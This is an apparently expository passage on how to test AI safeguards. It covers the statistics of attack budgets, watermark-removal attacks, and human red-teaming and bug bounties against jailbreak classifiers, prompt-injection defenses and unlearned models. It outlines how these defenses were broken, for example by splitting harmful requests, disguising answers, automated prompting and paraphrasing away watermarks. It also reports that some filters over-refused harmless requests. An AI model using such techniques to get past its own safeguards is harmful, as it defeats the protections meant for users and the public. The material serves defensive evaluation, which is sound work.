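Diaa and colleagues attacked four semantic schemes, SemStamp, k-SemStamp, PMark and SAMark. If the designers of these schemes promised that the mark survives edits that preserve meaning, a test using only marked text and a rewriting program is enough to flag the schemes. This verdict is inferred, because the evidence comes from the designers of a competing scheme, who used their own measure of content. The test relies only partly on hindsight, since Dipper could already rewrite whole passages in 2023.

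Testing with the same access does not refute the claims made for the green-list scheme or Unigram. Kirchenbauer and colleagues claimed that nobody can remove the green-list mark without changing a significant fraction of the tokens. Unigram's designers proved that, for text with enough variety, the number of edits needed to remove their mark grows in proportion to the text's length. Paraphrasers change half of the tokens or more, so their success in removing the marks is consistent with both claims. It would contradict a company that advertised either mark as immune to paraphrasing.

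An attacker who can query the generator could probably learn Unigram's fixed list, so testing with that access would contradict any claim that the secret key protects the scheme. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already disclosed that frequency counts reveal the lists in their green-list scheme. Queries to the detector exposed green-list schemes to forgery, but their designers' claims about removal don't cover forgery. Testing with access to the weights wouldn't contradict the claims made for any of these text schemes. The mark was never in the weights, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues offered their scheme for proprietary models.

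Gowal and colleagues claimed that SynthID-Image withstands everyday changes such as compression, cropping and filters, and none of the attacks here contradicts that. They also said that perfect security is impossible and that their main goal was to make black-box attacks computationally infeasible at scale. The version that Cao and colleagues tested probably did not meet that goal, because diffusion regeneration removed all 20 marks and took no more than a second per image. This too is an inference, and it rests on a small sample tested ten months after the paper appeared, but researchers had published the attack well before then.

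## Setting the attack budget and reporting it

Gowal and colleagues wanted black-box attacks on SynthID-Image to need too many resources to run at scale. Testing a goal like that requires setting an attack budget. The budget matters just as much for defenses whose designers never mention the resources an attack would need, because an attack that fails 100 times may succeed within the next 1,000 tries.

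### What an attack costs

Evaluators measure attack budgets in queries, computation, training steps, money or expert hours. Queries suit attacks on a service that accepts only text, and training steps suit attacks that fine-tune a model. Evaluators can compare different attacks by their cost in dollars, but prices change quickly, so the figure needs a date.

The units don't convert neatly into one another. Nasr and colleagues point out that a standard run of GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. Their own search attack used at most 800 queries per scenario, and the best person in their competition needed as few as 50. But a GCG query only checks how probable a certain reply is, and a processor can run many such checks at once. A query in the search attack runs an assistant through a whole office task, after another model has written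 the text to be tested. The person's 50 queries took human time. Query counts alone would therefore be a poor guide to which of these attacks an attacker has the resources to run.

Training steps have a similar problem. Among the original attacks on TAR that Qi and colleagues repeated, one used 32 texts per step and another used 64, so the second processed twice as much text over the same 1,000 steps.

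Even when budgets are measured in the same unit, a ranking of attacks at one budget may not hold at another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

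1 − (1 − p)^N.

An attack that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. A tester who stopped after 100 tries would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it work.

A run of failures only puts an upper limit on p, the success rate per attempt. At 95% confidence, the limit after N failures solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives about 3/N when N is large. If 300 attempts all fail, the limit is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 failures with no successes.

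Few people can do that many fine-tuning runs. Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR by running the same attacks five times each. If all five runs of an attack had failed, the upper confidence limit on its success rate would still have been 45%. A few reruns can therefore show that a defense is broken, but they provide only weak evidence that it is secure.

Grading errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successes do. If a grader mistakes one safe reply in 1,000 for a harmful one, a perfect defense will seem to fail on 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the attacker, the model and the grader as one random process. This simplifies the mathematics, but a grader that gives different verdicts on the same reply will then add successes that no attacker could use. *Concerns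 in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* leaves open how many of the extra successes from repeating a request are real and how many are incoherent replies that the grader counts as successes.

The formula also fails if the attempts are copies of one another. A model that always chooses the most likely word gives the same reply to the same prompt, so 1,000 identical queries amount to one attempt. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median over requests, and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A much lower figure would mean the tester had made far fewer real attempts than the report claimed.

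Attackers who learn from their failures violate the assumption in the other direction. Their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones, so a success rate measured on first attempts will probably understate what they can do.

### How success grows with sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) measured this growth for an attack that makes random changes to a request and keeps trying until one version works. Across many models, the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed

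−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within 100 attempts and 50% within 1,000. The formula then predicts 74% within 10,000. The researchers used such fits to forecast results from a tenth of the samples. For some models, including GPT-4o, success seemed to rise faster than the formula predicts.

Growth is probably this slow because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If θ is the success rate of one attempt at a particular request, the expected success rate after N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over all requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* models the variation in θ with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to four imaginary defenses that each fail against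 1% of single attempts.

| How the success rate varies between requests | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every request | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Moderate variation, beta(1, 99) | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Large variation, beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these defenses, even though the first is nearly useless against an attacker who keeps retrying and retrying doesn't improve the attacker's chances against the last.

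*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that attack success doesn't follow a clean power law, and it attributes the faster growth that others have seen at large N to limited dataset size. Once N is large enough to break even the hardest request in a set of 200, the remaining failures disappear quickly. A larger set would probably contain harder requests, which would keep the curve rising slowly. Forecasts beyond the tested budget are therefore useful for planning a longer test, but weak evidence of what that test would find.

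### Drawing the curve and finding where it levels off

The tester doesn't need a new experiment for every budget. If k of M stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them contains a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance is 19% for ten attempts and 75% for 50. Averaging over requests at each N gives the whole curve. This works for attempts made independently, but not for a search that learns as it goes, where the tester has to keep the original order.

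A median number of queries is a poor substitute for the curve if it leaves out the failures. Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 queries to the first success against Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. But the search failed in 53% of scenarios even after 800 queries, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800. In calculating queries to first success, *Depth, Not Breadth* also leaves out requests that the attack never broke.

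The curve should also count only successes that are useful to the attacker. Diaa and colleagues varied the budget of the attacker who had the detector and key for their watermark. With four rewrites to choose from at each step, 29.6% of the marked texts evaded detection. At the largest budget 85.4% did, but fewer than half of those kept enough of the content to count as successes, because the extra search tended to select worse rewrites. Reporting only the evasion rate at four rewrites would have overstated the watermark's robustness, and reporting only the rate at the largest budget would have understated it.

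When an attack's success curve goes flat, the defense may have no more weaknesses of the kind the attack can find, or the attack may be stuck. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. On 29 scenarios that they also gave to human attackers, the search succeeded in 69% within its 800 queries, but at least one person succeeded in every scenario, so the plateau was a limit of the search. They ran the search only once per scenario, and because results varied a lot between runs, they think independent restarts would help considerably.

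An evaluator can check for this by using part of the budget for fresh starts. If several short runs together break scenarios that one long run missed, the curve hasn't levelled off. The evaluator can also run the attack on the undefended model for comparison. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time both without a defense and with PromptGuard, so the 25% failure rate can't be attributed to PromptGuard.

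Neither check is certain to work, because some attacks improve suddenly. In the reinforcement learning attack on Data Sentinel, the attacking model's early prompts all failed. Midway through training it found a few prompts that partly got past the defense, and then it improved rapidly. A tester who stopped before then would have reported a strong defense. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, a tool that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing when measuring a fixed attack, but a stable score is a weaker reason to stop when the attack is still learning.

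### Whether cost counts as security

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept that many real systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has. But they argue that a defense does not have this kind of security if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

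Safe ratings offer an argument for a more modest standard. Qi and colleagues describe the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to a jeweler even though nobody takes it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. Qi and colleagues want designers of language model defenses to make similarly limited claims. They also allow that a defense may be worth having because it makes attacks harder for the average attacker, even if it does nothing against the best one.

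These positions are closer than they look. Nasr and colleagues also say that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attackers. The harder question is how often an attacker has to repeat the work. A burglar needs 15 minutes for each safe, but someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many requests does the work once and can then share it with anyone until the company blocks it. Retraining an open model is worse in this respect, since one person can pay for the training and publish a model that stays available permanently.

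A safe's rating is also useful partly because an alarm may bring the police before the rated time runs out. Similarly, a company that runs its own model can notice an account sending 256,000 strange queries and close it, but nobody is monitoring a model on an attacker's own computer. Increasing the effort an attack takes is therefore much more useful for a hosted model than for open weights. An attack that succeeds in 24 hours would be a serious failure for a tamper-resistant model but might be tolerable for a well-monitored service.

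A claim about the resources needed to break a defense should include the attacker's access and tools, the budget in each relevant unit, how many independent attackers tried, and what counted as success. It also needs a date, since better tools can reduce the resources an attack needs even if the defense hasn't changed.

### Expert hours to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's measurements come closest to a safe rating for commercial models. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, which the UK government describes as a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. The institute had nevertheless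 found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the request and the company. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reports about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. He says some of the latest models from different companies took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, so he credits the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards.

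In 2026 the institute's experts took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards, and customers may have received stronger ones.

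One search gives only a rough idea of how long the next would take. If a team is equally likely to succeed in each hour of work, a single search that lasts six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of about 1.6 to 240 hours. On the same assumption, even a 42-fold difference between single searches on two models is barely enough to rule out that the models are equally difficult. Repeating the search with separate teams would narrow these ranges but take considerable expert time. Hours spent in bounty programs, where companies pay outsiders for jailbreaks, are a different measure because the participants vary so much in skill.

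An attack budget stated in expert hours can also leave out a large amount of automated work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, an article in The Indian Express, describes four of the institute's experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. After it refused their direct requests, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. A criminal with the same hours but not the algorithm might have failed, so an evaluator should report the queries and tools along with the hours.

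### Training steps claimed and training steps measured

Designers of tamper-resistant models usually state attack budgets in training steps. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When outsiders tested the defenses, the best withstood only several hundred.

Most outsiders succeeded with fewer steps than the designers had tried, so the designers' budgets were not too small. The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but the attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated ran for 1,000. Extending a badly configured attack from 1,000 steps to 5,000 may only damage the model further. A claim of resistance to 5,000 steps is informative only if the tester also varied the attack's settings, as *TamperBench* does.

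Designers could report the fewest steps in which any attack they tried succeeded, and how many configurations they tried. This step count can only fall as outsiders find better attacks. If designers instead report the most steps a defense survived, they can make that number as large as they like by running a weak attack for longer.

### Failures that a larger budget would have exposed

Running the same attacks with a larger budget would have exposed RepNoise, probably TAR, and the ensemble of diverse image classifiers. The attack on the ensemble needed more steps, while the attacks on RepNoise and TAR needed more runs. The extra compute was small in all three cases.

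Breaking RMU required a different attack. Li and colleagues had already run GCG for five times the standard number of steps, but only a version adapted to the injected noise succeeded. A larger budget wouldn't have helped much against PIGuard either if the tester had spent it repeating AgentDojo's fixed attack, because this kind of filter normally classifies the same text the same way every time. Extra fine-tuning would probably not have exposed SEAM's weakness, since SEAM was built to withstand fine-tuning but was broken by an attack that needs no training.

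MELON falls between these cases. A persistent search with feedback usually broke it without any knowledge of its design, so a tester with a generous attack budget would have found the weakness.

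## Using human red-teamers and paying outsiders to break the defense

Red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, sometimes for a bounty. Automated searches for attacks can get stuck where a person would try something else. Human red-teaming costs much more than automated testing, and its results depend heavily on who takes part and what they have to gain.

### Designing a human test

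Four tests from 2024 and 2025 used human attackers in quite different ways. Nasr and colleagues held an open online competition in prompt injection. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used experienced red-teamers to talk chat models into answering harmful requests, as described in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Anthropic ran the other two tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. One was an invitation-only bounty, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The other was a public demonstration, and Anthropic reported its results in a 2025 web post with the same main title.

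The number of participants is a poor guide to how hard they tested a defense. Nasr and colleagues warn that most entries in an open competition may come from beginners and spammers. Li, Han and colleagues used at least six red-teamers per defense, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before release. For the closed bounty, Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Only about 183 were active, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times. An evaluator should report the number of active participants and recruit some specialists in the subject the defense is meant to protect.

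By Kerckhoffs's principle, red-teamers should know how the defense works. Anthropic described its system's architecture to the people it invited. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies do the same, but in their own competition they hid the models' names and didn't tell participants that defenses might be present. Their automated search was considerably more successful against MELON when it used details of the defense's design, so their human results may understate what informed people could do.

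Participants also need feedback on whether they are getting closer. In the competition, they watched the assistant's reasoning and actions live and learned immediately whether an attack had worked. In the closed bounty, they submitted a set of answers, learned which ones had enough detail to count, and could try once more. A criminal asking about weapons would get no such feedback and could check an answer only by following its instructions. Generous feedback therefore makes a test harder on the defense than a real attack would be, which is the safer error when the result will support a security claim.

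Li, Han and colleagues gave each red-teamer at most 30 minutes per request. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense, so the limit was long enough to expose weak defenses but too short to show that a defense is strong. People who broke Anthropic's later filters reported spending 27 hours or more on average, and a real attacker who wants one particular answer can keep trying for weeks.

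Submissions need more than one check. Li, Han and colleagues had a second person review every success, then checked the approved attacks with GPT-4o, which rejected 6% to 12% of them. The competition's automatic check sometimes failed, so human judges decided appeals. In Anthropic's demonstration, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader properly would have changed 0.26% of all results. A watermark-removal contest would also need a fixed measure of quality.

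Reviewers should also find out why an attack worked. One report in the closed bounty seemed to contain the complete break Anthropic was looking for, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count the report against the classifiers, which is fair for a claim about the classifiers alone. But a customer would care about the whole system, and a criminal could have used the same error.

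### A crowd against an automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the top scorer. In 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, participants wrote text to be planted in material the assistant would read. Each success earned 5,000 points, minus one for every token used. This encouraged participants to find new and shorter attacks, but also to keep refining attacks on challenges they had already beaten.

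The crowd broke all 29 of the scenarios that both it and the automated search attempted, while the search broke 69%. A scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded, so this compares many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So much of the crowd's advantage probably came from its size and variety. The crowd is still a reasonable model of the threat to a public product, which also faces many attackers.

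The competition gives far weaker evidence about how much each defense helped. For each one, Nasr and colleagues ran the same scenario with and without the defense and measured the share of submissions that succeeded. On Gemini-2.5 Flash, this share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard and from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. These increases more likely arose because different people attempted the two versions, or because people reused on one version what had worked on the other, than because the defenses made the model that much easier to attack. Randomly assigning participants to the defended or undefended version would have helped solve this problem.

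MELON seemed to make attacks harder. It reduced the share of successful submissions on five of the six models tested, including from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini-2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. People still produced 69 successful injections against it. On Gemini-2.5 Pro without extended reasoning, the reported share with MELON was 0.0%, although Nasr and colleagues say that participants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain the discrepancy if there were only a few successes among a very large number of submissions.

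### Conversations instead of single messages

Most automated jailbreaks send one message, but people using a chat model can ask follow-up questions. Li, Han and colleagues tested whether this difference matters for four defenses, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. For each request, up to three people tried in turn to jailbreak the model, each starting from scratch. They had only a chat interface, with no access to the model's weights or word probabilities.

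Three of the defenses were modified versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Circuit Breakers disrupts the model's internal activations when harmful content comes up. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model while an adversary disturbs those activations, and DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth defense, CYGNET, is Gray Swan AI's closed model, which also uses circuit breaking. The table gives attack success rates.

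| Defense | Best automated attack | All automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

CYGNET looked safer than Circuit Breakers under automated attack, but people broke it more often, so a company relying on automated results alone could have chosen the one more vulnerable to people. CYGNET's automated results come from its designers, who may have used a different system prompt, whereas the other automated results combine six attacks that Li, Han and colleagues ran with default settings.

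Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a one-to-one comparison between people and machines. The people had a time limit but could hold a conversation, while the automated attacks had a compute limit and got one message each. About 92% of the successful human attacks used more than one message, so the human advantage may have come from conversation rather than ingenuity. Limiting some red-teamers to a single message would help separate the two. Human testing also costs orders of magnitude more, and a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

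None of these cautions shows that the defenses work. A 70% success rate is evidence of a serious weakness in CYGNET, whether or not a well-designed automated attack could have matched it. Li, Han and colleagues also excluded successes that came only after CYGNET's detector had triggered. CYGNET's public chat ends the conversation at that point, but the programming interface they used let people continue. Including those successes would have raised the rate to 77.5%.

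Several red-teamers also complained that the defended models refused harmless requests or produced gibberish when certain words appeared, and one wrote that they would not want to use any of the models. A designer who measures usefulness only with a standard exam could miss such problems, as happened with TAR.

### People against an unlearned model

Li, Han and colleagues also tested RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous topics. Nathaniel Li, the first author, was also first author of the paper that proposed RMU. The team applied RMU to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and converted 43 of the multiple-choice WMDP biology questions into open-ended ones to rule out lucky guesses among four options.

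The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it and let them choose their own questions. The researchers stopped the exercise after 240 hours in total and graded every answer by hand. The red-teamers recovered answers to about 11 more of the 43 questions than all six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points.

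This is evidence against the claim that jailbreaks can't get the knowledge out of an unlearned model. The adapted GCG attack that recovered much of RMU's lost knowledge required access to the weights, but the red-teamers needed only a chat window. Since they were not biologists, they are unlikely to have supplied the answers themselves. The test used a new version of RMU on a different model, so the conclusion about RMU's resistance to jailbreaks is still an inference, though a stronger one than before.

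The human test was much less efficient than fine-tuning at testing for retained knowledge. An evaluator with the weights should fine-tune the model first, and use human red-teamers to find out what someone without the weights could extract.

### Anthropic's closed bounty

Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. In the closed bounty, run with the bug-bounty company HackerOne, participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

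Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

This result depends on counting each report or person separately. At the lower standard, even the most resistant question had four successful reports, so the reports together contained a passing answer to each of the ten questions. Nasr and colleagues pooled their participants' successes in this way, and under their rule the attackers of Anthropic's system would have scored 100%.

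Such a score would overstate the danger, because many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some participants rewrote a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others got the model to produce very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected terms. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weakest part of the system was the evaluation, not the safeguards. An expert could have read the answers and judged how much they would help, at some extra cost.

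The filters also blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic to Anthropic's Claude chatbot, so the company could not have used them commercially. A filter that strict gets part of its robustness from refusing legitimate requests, as PIGuard did. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks, but in the paper Anthropic did not test it with any other kind.

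### The public demonstration

Anthropic opened a version of its system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told them whether each answer passed. Almost 14,000 people tried it. Anthropic based its main analysis on the 339 who passed at least one question, and estimates that they spent a total of about 3,700 hours.

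Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline universal. On February 5, it had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

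A test that ended after five days would have shown a perfect record. The prizes may have attracted better attackers, or participants may have needed a few days to learn how the filters behaved, and the timing fits both explanations.

The two events are weak evidence about which system was stronger. The first system went 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, but if every hour of work is equally productive, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate as high as one every 1,600 hours. The second system's one success in 3,700 hours is well within that range. The events also differed in their questions, feedback and participants.

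### Later bounties on four versions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the filters, with maximum payments of $25,000 to $35,000. The previous generation checked requests and replies separately. The exchange classifier that replaced it reads each reply together with the request. The two-stage version screens everything with a classifier that needs little compute and sends suspicious cases to a stronger one. The production version does the first screening with a probe on the protected model's activations.

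There were again eight questions. A break counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Version | Queries | Serious breaks | Universal breaks | Serious breaks per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
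| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Finders of the four universal breaks against the previous generation reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, while the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Some of the earlier attackers split a harmful request into pieces across a longer text, and others got the model to disguise its answer. The bounty thus showed that checking requests and replies separately was a design flaw, and the exchange classifier was built in response.

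An attack that gets past the defense can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They don't think this offers much protection, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that lowers accuracy less.

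The falling rate in the last column is encouraging, but the number of breaks is small. If the production version had been as weak as the previous generation, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions, replacing half of the questions, giving participants practice questions with their grading rubrics, and increasing the rewards for universal jailbreaks while reducing those for narrower ones. Some of these changes probably helped attackers, and others may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes.

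Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage version without finding a universal jailbreak. This result was misleading, because experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize is evidence that nobody who was eligible, interested and willing to report found a qualifying break in time. How strongly it supports the defense depends first on the size of the prize. Suppose a skilled tester can earn $100 an hour elsewhere and cares only about income. A $15,000 prize is then worth pursuing only if she expects to succeed within 150 hours. If only the first success pays and she thinks there is an even chance that someone else will succeed before her, the limit drops to 75 hours. A jailbreak that takes 300 hours to find could remain undiscovered because testers would earn more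 doing other work.

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the closed bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Few experienced security specialists would work at that rate, but many people take part out of curiosity or for the reputation. Thousands tried the public demonstration, which offered no money at first.

Google's experience with ordinary software suggests that larger rewards attract better people. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied one of the company's programs after it raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024. Over the next six months, the program received more high-value bugs. Experienced participants turned to more valuable targets, and a few very productive newcomers joined, although the total number of newcomers did not increase. Total bugs per month rose by about 37%, but the evidence that the higher rewards caused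 this rise is inconclusive. Finding jailbreaks takes different skills from finding software bugs, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

A break can also be worth far more to a criminal than any of these prizes. When OpenAI tested its open models, it assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. At $100 an hour, that would buy 10,000 hours of expert work, about twice the estimated effort in the whole closed bounty, and the attacker could choose the experts. An unclaimed $15,000 prize is fairly good evidence that there are no easy jailbreaks, but very weak evidence that the defense would stop an attacker with that much money.

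Requiring a universal jailbreak makes the prize harder to claim. Sharma and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In a simple model where each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer their own version of this model only as an illustration, since real attackers can retry, combine several jailbreaks or look up a missing step elsewhere. The rule is too demanding for harms that need only one answer, so an unclaimed prize for a universal jailbreak doesn't support a claim that the model never answers a harmful question.

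Payment thresholds also affect what people look for. Participants in the closed bounty earned their money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it. In the later bounties, Anthropic added 5% for each answer that reached 75% of that detail.

Participants also usually don't have to fear a ban, as they would in real use. Anthropic says that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger its filters and update the classifiers when it finds a weakness, but it left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration. A bounty therefore tests the filter without some of the measures that would support it, so an unclaimed prize is slightly better evidence that the whole service is secure than that the filter alone is.

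Disclosure terms may deter people who want to keep a method secret or publish it freely. Participants in the demonstration had to follow Anthropic's disclosure policy, and those in the later bounties had to document how they developed their attacks. An evaluator should therefore publish the terms along with the result. Li, Han and colleagues released 537 of their successful jailbreak conversations, with sensitive material removed, so that others could learn from them. Designers can run these conversations on new defenses, but that would be a static test.

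### Holding the bounty before launch

For the academic defenses, a human test before publication would have been early enough to find the problem. Li, Han and colleagues attacked CYGNET in late July and early August 2024, about two months after its paper appeared, and the red-teamers used only what already existed in June. One half-hour attempt at each of the 240 requests takes up to 120 hours, but a smaller test would have been enough. Testing 40 requests would have taken up to 20 hours, and a success rate of only one in three would have produced about 13 successes on average against a defense that supposedly allowed none.

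Anthropic held its first bounty before launch, but on a prototype that refused too much to be usable. When it opened a system to the public, the first complete breaks came within a week. A bounty of a month or two on the version intended for customers would probably have found them, if it had attracted similar people. Anthropic would then have had to fix the weakness and repeat the test, because a new filter can have new flaws. Each later version had its own bounty.

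The test also has to cover the deployed software. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and a bounty on the classifier alone would miss them.

Participants in the two-stage version's bounty found no universal jailbreak, and holding the bounty earlier would not have changed that. A small expert team hired for the job and given automated tools, as the UK AI Security Institute does, might have found one.

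### What people caught and what they missed

Human red-teamers broke Circuit Breakers, LAT and CYGNET, three defenses that had done well under automated attack. The case against Circuit Breakers is close to demonstrated because it no longer depends on a newer attack algorithm. Li, Han and colleagues broke the defense through a chat window in the summer of 2024, on the benchmark its designers had used. The evidence against CYGNET is almost as good, though the system prompts may have differed. The case against LAT is an inference, because its designers may have used a different set of requests. If any of these designers had limited their claims to single messages, most of the human successes would not contradict them. DERTA did not need a human test, because the six automated attacks together had already succeeded on 68% of requests.

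The injection competition didn't add a new defense to the list, because the automated search had already succeeded against every defense involved.

The breaks of Constitutional Classifiers don't contradict the original paper. Sharma and colleagues claimed that their red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak in the prototype, which is still true. Anthropic had also said before the demonstration that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak. The demonstration would contradict the stronger claim that no universal jailbreak of the filters existed.

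People mostly missed flaws they lacked the tools or knowledge to find. The bounty participants missed universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version that experts found with automated help. The red-teamers who attacked RMU struggled with technical biology. Two of the three people who attempted every compared injection scenario did worse than a search program. Nobody limited to a chat window could have discovered that fine-tuning undoes RepNoise.

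## Running the same tests on defenses that hold up better

A test that rejects every defense cannot help anyone choose between them. Suppose ten of 100 published defenses work as claimed. If a protocol rejects all 100, each still has a 10% chance of being sound, the same as before the test. If the protocol instead passes eight of the ten sound defenses and five of the 90 broken ones, a defense that passes has an 8 in 13 chance (about 62%) of being sound. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often a protocol rejects a defense whose claim is true.

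Some standards are set so that every defense fails. Under the assumptions of *Watermarks in the Sand*, no watermark can survive every attacker who preserves output quality, so failing that standard doesn't show that one watermark is worse than another. For other tests, an evaluator can estimate how often they raise false alarms only by running them on defenses that probably work.

### How unlearning tests raise false alarms

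Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested the small model Phi-1.5 on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model could not have known the answers, because it was released before TOFU was written. The researchers trained it on 100 to 500 questions about some of the invented authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy rose significantly, although facts about one invented author shouldn't help with another. The researchers concluded that the questions share patterns a model can learn. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would probably have reported that the model had recovered the knowledge.

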